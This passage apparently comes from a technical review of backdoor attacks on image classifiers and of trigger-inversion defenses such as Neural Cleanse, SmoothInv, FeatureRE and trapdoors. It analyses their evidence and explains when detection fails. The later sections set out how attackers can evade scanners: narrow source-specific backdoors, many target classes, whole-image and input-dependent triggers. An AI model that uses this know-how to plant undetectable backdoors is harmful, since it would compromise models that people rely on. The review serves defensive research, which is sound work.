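| Dataset | BadNets | Blended picture | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.18% | 96.99% | 99.07% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.19% | 72.90% | 83.05% | 7.14% |
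| Tiny ImageNet | 34.49% | 91.50% | 50.56% | 10.70% |

Abad and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that alternative triggers are common and "emerge naturally" from backdoor training. But these rates, like the results of their search along the backdoor direction, lack a baseline. They don't report the success rate toward class 0 in a clean network or toward the other classes in the backdoored one. If PGD also reached 98 percent for the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, the backdoor would have made no visible difference. The CLIP experiments described earlier included both baselines and showed a clear difference, but they tested universal perturbations.

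All four backdoors in the table have the same target class, so comparing them provides a partial control. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate is 34.49 percent for the patch and 91.50 percent for the blended picture. The type of backdoor therefore seems to affect how easily PGD reaches the class, assuming the separate training runs are otherwise comparable. Without a clean network, we can't tell whether the blended picture brought class 0 closer, the patch moved it farther away, or both.

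The input-aware backdoor suggests that a backdoor can make its target *harder* to reach. PGD succeeded on only 22.34 percent of CIFAR-10 images, about a quarter of the rate for the other backdoors. One reason may be that the input-aware trigger changes images drastically, so a network can respond to it without responding to faint changes. Abad and colleagues measured how similar clean and triggered images look with SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.014 for the input-aware trigger and 0.942 for the patch. At a limit of 32/255, however, the targeted attack reached 93.63 percent.

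Abad and colleagues contrast the 1.03 percent for untargeted attacks with their own attack guided by the backdoor direction, which succeeded on every image with the same WaNet backdoor. But their attack was aimed at the target class, used 200 steps instead of 20 and had four times the pixel limit. Plain targeted PGD reached 99.07 percent with the untargeted attack's settings, so nearly all of the difference comes from choosing the target in advance.

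The guidance did not improve the success rate either. At 32/255, plain targeted PGD did as well as the guided attack or slightly better for every backdoor and dataset on ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet with the BadNets patch, for example, plain PGD succeeded on 93.20 percent of images and the guided attack on 89.48 percent. The guided perturbations aligned more closely with the backdoor direction, so perturbations can use the backdoor more without reaching its class more often. This suggests that there are other ways to reach the class that work about as well.

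### Planting a target class to catch attackers

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, used the attractor idea as a defense against adversarial examples. The owner of a network plants backdoors in it deliberately, so that an attacker's search will find these instead of the network's natural weaknesses. They call the planted weaknesses "trapdoors." The defense works as follows:

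1. The owner chooses one or more classes to protect from targeted attacks.
2. For each protected class, the owner trains the network to output that class when a secret pattern appears, much as in a BadNets attack.
3. The owner runs images with the pattern through the network and records the activations they produce in a late or intermediate layer. These activations form the trapdoor's signature.
4. When the network is in use, a detector compares the activations of each input with the signatures and raises an alarm if they are too similar.

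The signature has to capture more than the predicted class, because the network also assigns genuine images of a protected class to that class, and a useful detector must not flag them. The detector works only if adversarial examples resemble the trapdoor more closely than genuine images do. This makes the test stricter than Mu and colleagues' feature comparison.

Shan and colleagues report that the detector caught adversarial examples with high accuracy in image, face and traffic-sign recognition, with negligible effect on normal classification. The attacks included PGD and several other optimization methods. They also give a proof that trapdoors lead the attacker's search to inputs with features very similar to the trapdoor's. Because the proof and the detector both concern features, the perturbation itself need not look like the secret pattern.

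The basic version of the defense assumes the attacker can inspect the network's weights but does not have the training data or the detector. An attacker who knows about trapdoors might try to remove them from a copy of the network and search that copy for adversarial examples. Shan and colleagues found that examples found this way did not transfer to the protected network.

These experiments support the idea that a planted shortcut can attract a *targeted* attack, but they don't show that an untargeted attack would end up in the protected class rather than a neighboring one. Shan and colleagues design the owner's trapdoors to be smaller and easier to find than any natural weakness, whereas most backdoor attackers want to avoid detection and so have reason to do the reverse.

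Even with this advantage, trapdoors don't capture every attack. Shan and colleagues developed attacks tailored to the design with an outside collaborator, and they acknowledge that these weaken the defense. Nicholas Carlini partly broke it in 2020. An attacker who evades the detector has found a perturbation that reaches the protected class without matching the trapdoor's signature, so adding a trapdoor does not remove the other perturbations that lead to that class.

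## Do universal perturbations rebuild the trigger?

A perturbation can reach the target class by a route other than the planted shortcut, as the attacks on trapdoors showed. Even a perturbation that uses the shortcut need not look like the trigger. The two can resemble each other in three ways:

- **Pixels:** the recovered pattern has the trigger's position, shape and colors.
- **Activations:** the pattern changes the network's internal features as the trigger does.
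- **Effect:** the pattern sends the same images to the same class.

The search selects patterns for their effect, so finding one that acts like the trigger is more informative if the pattern also works on images the search did not use and fails on a clean network.

### Building a targeted universal perturbation

Xu and colleagues begin their search for a trigger with a targeted universal perturbation v. For a class t, they compute it from about 300 clean images:

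1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x and check whether the network assigns x + v to t.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra change r, in the L2 norm, for which the network assigns x + v + r to t.
4. Add r to v, keeping v within a size limit.
5. Keep going through the images until v sends more than 60 percent of them to t.

Step 3 uses DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current image, moves the image to the decision boundary of this approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes.

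The earlier linear example shows why these steps can add up to something like a trigger. For an input with u = 5, the shortest change has length 1.21 and lies almost entirely along the trigger. With this change added, an input with u = 7 is still 4 points short of the target class, so it needs another step of 4/8.25, or about 0.49, in the same direction. The total is 1.70, which matches the example's length for a universal perturbation. In a deep network without a backdoor, different images may need steps in different directions, which partly cancel.

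The second stage writes v as a mask m multiplied by a pattern and adjusts both, for up to 500 rounds, to minimize

cross-entropy toward t − SSIM(x, x′) + |m|

The first and third terms are also in Neural Cleanse's search. The second keeps the changed image x′ similar to the original.

Xu and colleagues argue that the starting point matters because Neural Cleanse barely changes its random initial pattern. They say that such methods optimize only the mask, but Wang and colleagues' formula solves for both the mask and the pattern. The pattern probably changes little instead because it is multiplied by the mask, a design Tao and colleagues criticized. Where the mask is close to 0, changing the pattern hardly changes the image.

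### Trigger or class feature?

A search for a pattern that makes the model predict the target class can find an ordinary feature of that class, such as an airplane's wings, instead of the trigger. Xu and colleagues say this is why Neural Cleanse and TABOR missed backdoors on CIFAR-10. They show recovered patterns beside the original triggers but don't measure how similar the two are.

They used a small MNIST network with a backdoor for class 1 to test whether the search produces features of the trigger or of the class. They removed the penalty on mask size and searched for a pattern for each of the ten digits. The search produced features of the digit itself for the nine clean classes and features of the trigger for class 1.

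This supports the idea that the perturbation resembles the trigger in pixels, but only for one simple network and only as judged by eye. The loss still contained the SSIM term, which favors a small patch over a whole digit. Xu and colleagues expect the result to be less clear on datasets such as GTSRB, where adding an ordinary class feature may change the image no more than adding the trigger does.

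An input-dependent trigger changes with each input, so there is no single pattern to rebuild. In 15 VGG-16 networks with such backdoors, USB still identified the correct target class every time, while Neural Cleanse flagged none. But USB's patterns had an average norm of 0.13, compared with 12.37 for networks with a 4 by 4 patch trigger. It is hard to see how such a small change could redirect most images, and Xu and colleagues do not explain it. The result is stronger evidence that the target class looked unusual than that USB found a usable trigger.

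### Comparing recovered patterns with the originals

Wang and colleagues made the most complete comparison, covering pixels, activations and effect in all six of their backdoored models. The recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5 percent of images, and the original triggers worked on more than 97.0 percent. The recovered masks were all smaller than the originals, with norms of 12.00 versus 16 on MNIST and 311.24 versus 3,481 for Trojan Square.

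To compare activations, they ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how differently each responds to clean and triggered images. The attack still worked with all but the top 1 percent set to zero. They then measured the average activation of that top 1 percent on 1,000 images. The last column below gives the increase in activation caused by the recovered pattern as a share of the increase caused by the original trigger.

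| Model | Same position? | Activation: clean, recovered, original | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | yes | 1.19, 4.20, 4.74 | 85% |
| GTSRB | yes | 42.86, 270.11, 304.05 | 87% |
| YouTube Face | yes | 137.21, 1003.56, 1172.29 | 84% |
| PubFig | yes | 5.38, 19.28, 25.88 | 68% |
| Trojan Square | no | 2.14, 8.10, 17.11 | 40% |
| Trojan Watermark | no | 1.20, 6.93, 13.97 | 45% |

For the four white square triggers, the search found the right corner and roughly the right shape. Some pixels were missing on MNIST and PubFig, and many recovered pixels in the color-image models were not white. For the two Trojan models, the patterns appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different from the triggers.

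Wang and colleagues conclude that the original and recovered triggers activate the same neurons. The table supports this, but in the Trojan models the recovered triggers increase activation less than half as much as the originals and still work almost every time. This fits the earlier experiment with shifted features, in which a little over half of the trigger's internal effect was usually enough.

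The comparison would be stronger if it included real images of the target class. Some of these neurons may respond to the class itself, in which case any pattern that makes the model predict the class would activate them.

### Why pixels go missing

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences in pixels. The optimizer removes unneeded parts of the trigger, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and color.

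An invented example shows how the first reason works. Suppose the target class starts 10 points behind, and each of the trigger's 16 white pixels adds one point. With only two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the target's score minus the other class's score. If each pixel costs 0.1, the totals are as follows:

| Pixels kept | Target's lead | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy plus cost of pixels |
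|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 0.002 | 1.602 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.018 | 1.418 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.127 | 1.327 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.313 | 1.413 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.693 |

Removing the first few pixels barely raises the cross-entropy because the target class scores well above the others. Below 12 pixels, each further removal raises the cross-entropy by more than it reduces the penalty. This number matches the norm of 12.00 on MNIST because of the per-pixel penalty chosen here. If some pixels add more to the target class's score than others, the optimizer keeps those and drops the weaker ones.

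The second reason is that a network that responds to any bright patch in the corner fits the training data as well as one that responds only to the exact white square. Every poisoned image contains the complete square, and no correctly labeled image contains half a square or a red one. Attacks such as WaNet and the input-aware attack also train on correctly labeled images with wrong triggers to prevent such loose responses.

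The Trojan triggers also differ because their designer chose patterns that strongly excite particular neurons. Wang and colleagues suggest that this affects other neurons too, letting a wider range of patterns activate the backdoor. The search then finds the smallest of these patterns, which need not contain any part of the attacker's square or watermark.

### When per-image and universal perturbations agree

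If a shortcut to one class exists, a perturbation made for a single image may use it, as a universal one does. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector based on this idea that needs only a few clean images per class.

For each class k, they compute two kinds of perturbation. The universal one must change the predictions for images of all other classes but leave images of class k alone, as a trigger for k would. The per-image ones must each send a single image to k. Both searches penalize the size of the mask. For each image x, they then compute

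similarity = cos( r(x with the universal perturbation), r(x with its own perturbation) )

where r gives the features just before the final layer. For the target class of a backdoored network, the similarities were concentrated near 1. For other classes, and for every class in clean networks, they were spread around 0.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks, trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB or a nine-class version of ImageNet. The table shows how many each method classified correctly.

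| Method | Backdoored networks | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, fixed threshold of 0.7 | 82 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| Similarity, outliers by MAD | 74 of 85 | 67 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse, outliers by MAD | 48 of 85 | 54 of 85 |

The second row is the fairer comparison with Neural Cleanse, because using a fixed threshold requires knowing in advance which value works. Weak backdoors were harder to detect. With 0.5 percent of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 30 percent of images, and a backdoored network had a higher similarity score than a clean one in only 82 percent of pairs.

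The agreement is consistent with the PGD experiments, even though many per-image perturbations there did not follow the backdoor direction. Those attacks were untargeted, and their L-infinity limit prevented them from producing a patch. The per-image attack here targets the class and can change a few pixels by any amount.

Part of the contrast could come from the different goals of the two kinds of perturbation. The universal perturbation only has to change predictions, so for an ordinary class k it may move images into various classes, while the per-image perturbations move them all into k. Their features would then differ even if neither used the backdoor. For the backdoor's target, both probably move images into the same class, and that alone would make their features more alike. Comparing only images that both perturbations move into k would remove this effect.

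Neither feature vector comes from a triggered image, so the test does not directly measure resemblance to the trigger. But the published images show universal perturbations that share visible patterns with the triggers. For the more complicated watermark triggers on ImageNet, the perturbations contain far fewer pixels than the triggers themselves.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that targeted no class. Starting from a photograph or random noise, they looked for a sparse change that maximizes a weighted sum of the network's features. In backdoored networks, the result often had the trigger's shape, while in clean ones it looked like noise. The recovered shape moved when they moved the trigger and grew when they enlarged it, but it did not always match the trigger's position or color. They attribute this to convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position.

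### Trigger colors in smoothed classifiers

Adversarial perturbations for ordinary networks usually look like noise, even when they use visible features. Networks that resist small perturbations have more interpretable gradients, so adversarial examples for them tend to show recognizable features of the new class. *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) used this property to make triggers visible without retraining the backdoored network.

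Their method, denoised smoothing, replaces the classifier f with

g(x) = the most probable class of f(D(x + δ)), with δ drawn from a normal distribution

where D is a separate network that removes noise. A small perturbation has little influence on g because it is weak compared with the random noise δ. Sun and colleagues then run an untargeted attack on g with a large L2 limit of 20 or 60, and a person looks for suspicious patches of color in the results. The person either copies a color into a plain square or cuts out the whole patch, and tests it as a trigger on the original classifier.

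The patches mostly had the trigger's colors, except when the trigger was random noise. In a classifier for five ImageNet classes, the best new trigger worked on 89.20 percent of images, compared with 72.60 percent for the attacker's original trigger. The new triggers also outperformed the originals by about 4 to 9 percentage points in the five other ImageNet classifiers listed with it.

For most of these classifiers, Sun and colleagues had retrained only the final layer of an existing network, so the poisoned data could not change the layers that detect colors and shapes. It could only change how much weight the final layer gives to features that the trigger happened to activate. Another patch can therefore outperform the trigger by activating those features more strongly.

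Results for a black-and-white trigger on pictures of pandas showed even more clearly that a patch can work without looking like the trigger. The adversarial examples contained no distinct patch of color, although their black regions tended to have straight horizontal or vertical edges, like those in the trigger. Two noisy patches cut from these examples looked nothing like the trigger but worked on 88.60 and 83.00 percent of images, compared with 75.80 percent for the original trigger.

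The choice of patch depends on a person's judgment, so Sun and colleagues also tested people unfamiliar with backdoors. Fifteen participants, in three groups of five, judged 50 TrojAI classifiers each. Those who saw adversarial examples of smoothed classifiers were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who saw ordinary adversarial examples. The triggers built by the group that saw the smoothed classifiers' examples worked on 97 percent of images in poisoned classifiers and 6 percent in clean ones. The low rate in clean classifiers makes it unlikely that the patches were ordinary adversarial patches that would fool any network.

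The experiments provide less evidence about whether untargeted attacks prefer the target class. Many of the illustrations come from classifiers with only two classes, pandas and airplanes, where any successful attack on a panda must change the label to airplane.

### Recovering a trigger from one image

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, replaced the human judgment with a targeted search called SmoothInv. It starts from one clean image x and looks for a perturbation p that minimizes

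−log G_t(x + p), subject to |p|₂ ≤ ε

Here G_t is the probability of class t, averaged over 40 noisy copies of the image. The search needs no mask or size penalty, only a size limit ε, which was 5 or 10 in the main experiments. The method was tested with and without a denoiser.

They then added each perturbation to other images. The table compares the average success of the original triggers, a plain attack without smoothing, and SmoothInv without a denoiser.

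| Trigger | Original | Plain attack | SmoothInv | What SmoothInv drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green polygon, 1,126 pixels | 100% | 36% | 88% | green area on the foreground object |
| Square of random colors, 900 pixels | 54% | 54% | 88.2% | separate red, green and blue spots |
| Pattern of 9 pixels | 99.3% | 84.1% | 99.5% | high-contrast pixels in the correct corner |
| Single pixel | 79.7% | 84.9% | 99.5% | high-contrast pixels in the correct corner |

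SmoothInv placed its recovered patterns where the triggers had appeared in training. The attacker had put the polygon on foreground objects and the small patterns in the top left corner, and the recovered patterns appeared there too. The square had appeared at random positions, and the colored spots recovered for it also varied in position.

Given the same single image, Neural Cleanse produced patterns that worked on at most 16 percent of other images. The comparison favors SmoothInv somewhat, because Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of noise level and size limit for each starting image and kept the most successful perturbation. Still, a perturbation made for one image worked on nearly all others, which is strong evidence of a common route to the target class. Perturbations for the other classes barely worked on new images, so Sun and Kolter could identify the target by comparing classes.

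The method can recover a trigger's position without recovering its appearance. When Sun and Kolter used a 10 by 10 patch of random noise as the trigger, the denoiser removed it along with the added noise, and the backdoor stopped working in the smoothed classifier. Without the denoiser, a dense, colorful pattern appeared in the correct corner. This pattern worked on 64.84 percent of images with a limit of 10 and on 91.24 percent with a limit of 20.

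### A universal perturbation that leaves the trigger intact

A universal perturbation can help detect a backdoor without resembling the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) compute an untargeted universal perturbation from 300 clean images and add it to each incoming image. If the prediction changes, they treat the image as clean. If the prediction stays the same, they assume that the image contains a trigger that keeps it in the target class.

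| Dataset | Triggered images detected | Clean images recognized as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.63% | 90.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.76% | 89.82% |
| GTSRB | 99.91% | 98.85% |

Xue and colleagues explain that the universal perturbation disrupts the main content of an image but hardly affects the trigger. Per-image perturbations worked less well, and detection fell to 65.22 percent in the worst case. A per-image attack has to counteract the trigger to change the prediction for a triggered image, much as PGD did when it moved triggered images against the backdoor direction.

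The high detection rates fit two opposite explanations. The perturbation might have nothing in common with the trigger, as Xue and colleagues suppose. Or it might use the shortcut, which would send clean images to the target class and keep triggered images there.

The method wrongly flagged 9.34 percent of clean Fashion-MNIST images and 10.18 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images, which hints that the perturbation sends most images to a single class. Images that already belong to that class would keep their label, so the method would flag them, and they make up 10 percent of a balanced ten-class dataset. The class could be the backdoor's target or a dominant label of the kind found in clean networks. Counting how many perturbed clean images the network assigns to each class would show which it is.

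*Cassandra* (2020) also proposes a detector that could work even if none of the perturbations looked like a trigger. The detector is a second classifier trained on universal perturbations from clean and backdoored networks, on the hypothesis that the two sets differ.

### What a search can recover

How much of a trigger a search recovers depends mainly on the type of trigger:

| Trigger | Position | Shape and color |
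|---|---|---|
| Small patch in a fixed place | usually correct | roughly correct, with missing pixels or changed colors |
| Large patch in a fixed place | correct for PubFig | only part of the patch |
| Patch placed at random | varies | some of the colors |
| Patch of random noise | correct in SmoothInv's test | different colors and pattern |
| Trojan square or watermark | wrong | different |
| Input-dependent trigger | no fixed pattern to recover | no fixed pattern to recover |

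In the CLIP experiments, universal patterns sent most images to a WaNet target, much as the trigger does. They could not have matched the trigger pixel for pixel, because WaNet warps the image instead of adding a fixed pattern. A blended trigger is a fixed picture, so a search could in principle recover it, but a search that favors small patches, as Neural Cleanse does, is unlikely to.

Many patterns can activate the same backdoor, so the recovered pattern depends partly on the search method. Neural Cleanse searches for compact patches, while SmoothInv searches for changes that still work under random noise. Two methods can recover different working patterns from the same network, neither identical to the attacker's trigger. Retraining a network to resist one recovered pattern may therefore leave others that still work.

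## Why do trigger-inversion defenses depend on the gap, and when does it fail them?

A defender who scans a model by trigger inversion has no triggered image to examine and infers a backdoor from one unusually small pattern. The inference depends on several premises:

- The attacker's trigger is a single change that works on many images.
- The trigger is small, in the norm that the search uses, compared with what the other classes need.
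- It works on images from all or nearly all of the other classes.
- Most classes have no backdoor, so the target class stands out.
- The search finds a pattern about as small as the trigger.

If one of these premises is false, the target class can look ordinary even though the backdoor works. Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are uninfected because an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model risks detection. They also tested Neural Cleanse on attacks that violate some of these premises.

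### Large triggers and triggers that cover the image

The size at which a trigger becomes too large to detect varies by dataset. The limit of 14 by 14 pixels on GTSRB, mentioned earlier, is 19 percent of the image. Wang and colleagues detected triggers covering up to 18 percent of the image on MNIST and up to 39 percent on YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. With more classes, an uninfected class needs a larger pattern, so a larger trigger can still be detected. But GTSRB and MNIST have almost the same limit even though GTSRB has 43 classes and MNIST has ten, so the number of classes can't be the only factor.

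Detection also depends on how much mask sizes vary among the other classes. In the earlier invented model where the other nine classes had mask sizes from 48 to 62 pixels, the anomaly index flags the target class if its mask is smaller than about 43 pixels. In the model where those sizes ranged from 25 to 90, the median is the same, but the target's mask would have to be smaller than 1.6 pixels to be flagged.

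Complicated trigger patterns are less of a problem for Neural Cleanse than large triggers. When Wang and colleagues gave every pixel of the square trigger a random color, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four models they tested. Triangle and checkerboard triggers on GTSRB didn't defeat it either.

Triggers that change the whole image are harder to detect because the mask norm counts how much of the image a pattern overwrites. A photo filter, for example, can recolor every pixel and leave the picture easy to recognize. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) compared several searches on CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for each type of trigger and 20 clean ones. K-Arm is a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, and FeatureRE, the paper's own method, searches the network's internal features. The table shows how many networks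 each method flagged.

| Networks | TABOR | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| WaNet warp | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Input-aware trigger | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| No backdoor | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

TABOR and K-Arm detected every network with a patch trigger. But TABOR flagged the same number of networks with warping or input-aware triggers as it did clean networks, so its verdicts could not distinguish these backdoored networks from clean ones.

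### Triggers that change with the image

An input-aware backdoor varies its trigger with the input, so it has no single trigger whose size could bound the universal distance. The target class may still be close, but the attack doesn't guarantee it.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, Universal Soldier (USB) caught 15 input-aware backdoors, and Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected none of them. The average norm of the recovered patterns was 0.0 for Neural Cleanse and 1.8 for TABOR. Xu and colleagues don't explain the zero. It can't be a universal distance, because an empty mask leaves an image unchanged and so can't move it to another class. The search may have shrunk the mask to nothing after failing to find a working pattern. If so, the result shows only that the search failed, and we still don't know how far away the target class was.

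Xu and colleagues blame the random starting point, which contains none of the features that an input-aware trigger uses. Universal Soldier's success is hard to interpret, as noted earlier, but the older searches also failed in the comparison above, where TABOR, K-Arm and ABS each missed at least 17 of 20 input-aware backdoors.

WaNet's trigger warps the image instead of adding a fixed pattern, yet Tao and colleagues' search found small fixed patterns for WaNet targets. After inspecting these patterns, they concluded that the models had picked up simple features during poisoning, such as curly lines. A fixed pattern can contain curly lines even though it can't warp an image. So a trigger that isn't a fixed pattern may still let a small fixed pattern move images into the target class, depending on what the network learned from the poisoned images.

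### Backdoors that work on only some classes

Suppose a trigger turns a 7 into a 4 but has no effect on other digits. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that sends more than 99 percent of all images to class 4. The trigger works on only one of the nine digits other than 4, so the search must add to the pattern until it also moves the remaining eight to class 4. The resulting mask may be as large as that of an uninfected class.

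Wang and colleagues adapted their method by running a separate search for every pair of source and target classes and looking for unusually small masks among the pairs. They tested it successfully on an MNIST model with a backdoor for a single pair. The number of searches grows quickly with the number of classes, from 90 for MNIST to about 1.64 million for YouTube Face. At the 14.6 seconds per search they measured for YouTube Face, testing all the pairs would take about 278 days. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of N, the number of classes, to a factor of log N, but they leave its evaluation to future work.

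A search over pairs will also flag natural neighbors, such as the nearly identical road signs described earlier, along with any planted backdoor.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI program, describe a theoretical reason why such narrow backdoors may be hard to detect by any method. They compare two probability distributions over inputs and labels: the one for the ordinary task and the one for the task with the backdoor. In the ideal case, where the backdoored model differs from a clean one only on triggered inputs, the total variation distance d between the distributions satisfies

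d ≤ βp / (1 − q + βp)

Here p is the probability that the trigger would work on an ordinary input, q is the probability that an ordinary input already looks like a triggered one, and β measures how heavily the backdoor task weights triggered inputs. The bound requires βp to be at least q.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, triggered inputs almost never occur naturally (q ≈ 0), and β = 1. An all-to-one backdoor has p = 0.9, which limits d to 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. With one source class, p is 0.1 and the limit drops to about 0.09, because the narrow backdoor changes the overall task much less. Reese and colleagues hold that the distance d determines how detectable a backdoor is, but the bound doesn't give the size of the pattern a search would recover.

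### Many target classes

If an attacker plants a separate trigger for each of several classes, the masks for all of those classes may be small. The anomaly index compares each class's mask size with those of the other classes, so each additional target class makes the other targets stand out less.

The earlier ten-class example starts with one target at size 12. The table shows how the index breaks down as the smallest other classes also become targets and drop to 12.

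| Target classes | Sizes of the remaining masks | Median | MAD | Index of each target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48, 50, 51, 53, 54, 55, 57, 60, 62 | 53.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 51, 53, 54, 55, 57, 60, 62 | 53.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 53, 54, 55, 57, 60, 62 | 53.5 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 54, 55, 57, 60, 62 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 0.7 |

With five target classes, none crosses the threshold of 2, although each needs less than a quarter of the perturbation that any non-target class needs.

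Real models reached the limit earlier. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 infected classes out of 10 on MNIST, 24 out of 65 on PubFig and 375 out of 1,283 on YouTube Face. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult beyond 8 out of 43. Planting many backdoors also makes the attack less successful in some models. On YouTube Face, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6 percent of the classes had their own trigger.

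On GTSRB, only the outlier test failed. The search still found a smaller mask for every infected class than for any uninfected class, and the recovered patterns resembled the triggers. A person looking at the patterns could therefore still suspect a model that the index had not flagged.

FeatureRE applies fixed limits to each search instead of comparing classes. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested it on ten CIFAR-10 networks with an all-to-all backdoor, in which every class is a target for one other class. FeatureRE detected nine of them and wrongly flagged one of ten clean networks. However, fixed limits require the defender to know in advance what is normal for the kind of model under test.

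Several triggers can also lead to the same class. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers on GTSRB, each a white square at a different position with an attack success rate above 90 percent. One run of their method identified only one of the nine, which is enough to expose the target class but not to describe the whole backdoor.

### When the search misses a nearby pattern

The target class can be close and still escape detection if the optimizer doesn't find the short route. One pixel is enough to show how Neural Cleanse gets stuck. Suppose the pixel has a value of 0.5, making it white (1.0) would activate the backdoor, and the random starting pattern has a value of 0.2 there. The changed pixel is

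x′ = (1 − m) · 0.5 + m · 0.2

A larger m makes the pixel darker, which is the wrong direction, so the optimizer reduces m. The effect of changing the pattern's value is proportional to m, so once m is close to 0, the optimizer barely corrects the 0.2, even though a white value with a large m would be much better.

Tao and colleagues replaced the product of mask and pattern with two separate quantities for each pixel, p for an increase and n for a decrease:

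x′ = clip( x + ½(tanh p + 1) − ½(tanh n + 1) )

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens near −1 and 1, so each term lies between 0 and 1 and has a long flat stretch near both ends. "Clip" keeps the result within the valid pixel range. Using two tanh terms puts "no change" on a flat part of each curve, where most pixels can stay. A single tanh running from a full decrease to a full increase would put "no change" on the steepest part of the curve, where the optimizer would rarely settle.

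The benefit of the new search depended on the type of backdoor. On 300 TrojAI models with polygon triggers, putting it into K-Arm raised accuracy, already close to 90 percent, by only 2 percent, though the recovered patterns shrank from 381 to 86 pixels in one example and from 616 to 351 in another. For WaNet, the new search raised detection from none of the tested models to all of them.

A better starting point for the search can help even when the trigger is an ordinary patch. Xu and colleagues tested 15 networks backdoored by the Latent Backdoor attack with a 4 by 4 trigger. Neural Cleanse detected 11 of the backdoors and found patterns with an average norm of 19.71, while Universal Soldier detected 14 with an average norm of 12.37. Neural Cleanse's patterns were about half as large as those it found in clean networks, but this gap wasn't enough to expose all of the backdoors.

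Stopping the search early saves time but also risks missing the target class. K-Arm searches in rounds, picking one class at a time partly at random and favoring classes whose patterns are already small or shrinking quickly. Reese and colleagues report that this cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. In one TrojAI model, the target's pattern remained larger than many others until the fifth round and became unusually small only later. A scanner that dropped the classes with the largest patterns after the first round would have missed the target.

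### Measuring the distance in another space

A better optimizer doesn't help if no small pixel pattern exists. Two methods from the same group therefore look for other kinds of change, but both still require the change to be small in some sense.

FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer into a part A, which turns an image into features, and a part B, which turns features into a prediction. It searches for a function F that transforms images and a mask M that selects features. For class k, the two should minimize

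ℓ( B( (1 − M) · A(x) + M · t ), k )

where ℓ is the classification loss and t is the average of the selected features over the transformed images. The search thus keeps most of a clean image's features and replaces only the selected ones. It has three limits:

- F may change the images only by a limited amount, measured by mean squared error.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values for all transformed images.
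- M may cover only a small part of the feature space, by default 5 percent.

F is a neural network, so it can change each image differently and imitate a warp or a filter. Without the second limit, F could probably also produce ordinary adversarial examples, which work in clean networks too. Requiring the same internal signal for every image makes the search more specific to backdoors, and it fits the earlier finding that a trigger moves the features of different images similarly.

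FeatureRE flags a model if the replacement sends more than 80 percent of the images to k. It needs a short distance in feature space rather than a short universal distance in pixels. Using ten clean images per class, it averaged 93 percent detection accuracy across datasets and attacks. The limits set the balance between missed backdoors and false alarms. On networks with input-aware backdoors, raising the limit on image changes from 0.05 to 0.35 increased detections from 18 to 20 of 20, and false alarms from 0 to 3 of 20.

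Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but apply them after converting the image into another form:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ )

The function φ converts the image to another form, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. This can help because the same trigger can be large in one form and small in the other. For example, faint regular stripes change every pixel of an image but only a few entries in its frequency spectrum.

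The defender doesn't know which form suits the trigger, so UNICORN learns φ and its inverse as two neural networks, along with the mask and the pattern. It limits the mask to 10 percent of the converted image and requires the result to look similar to the original image. It also requires a small set of internal features to produce the target class even when the other features come from a different image.

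The table compares how many unseen images the recovered triggers sent to the target class in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blended picture | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| Photo filter ("1977") | 63.63% | 96.54% |
| WaNet (warp) | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| BPP (fewer color levels) | 55.83% | 99.33% |

Neural Cleanse did nearly as well on the blended picture as on the patch, so its weakness with blended triggers may be more in assessing the pattern's size than in finding a pattern that works.

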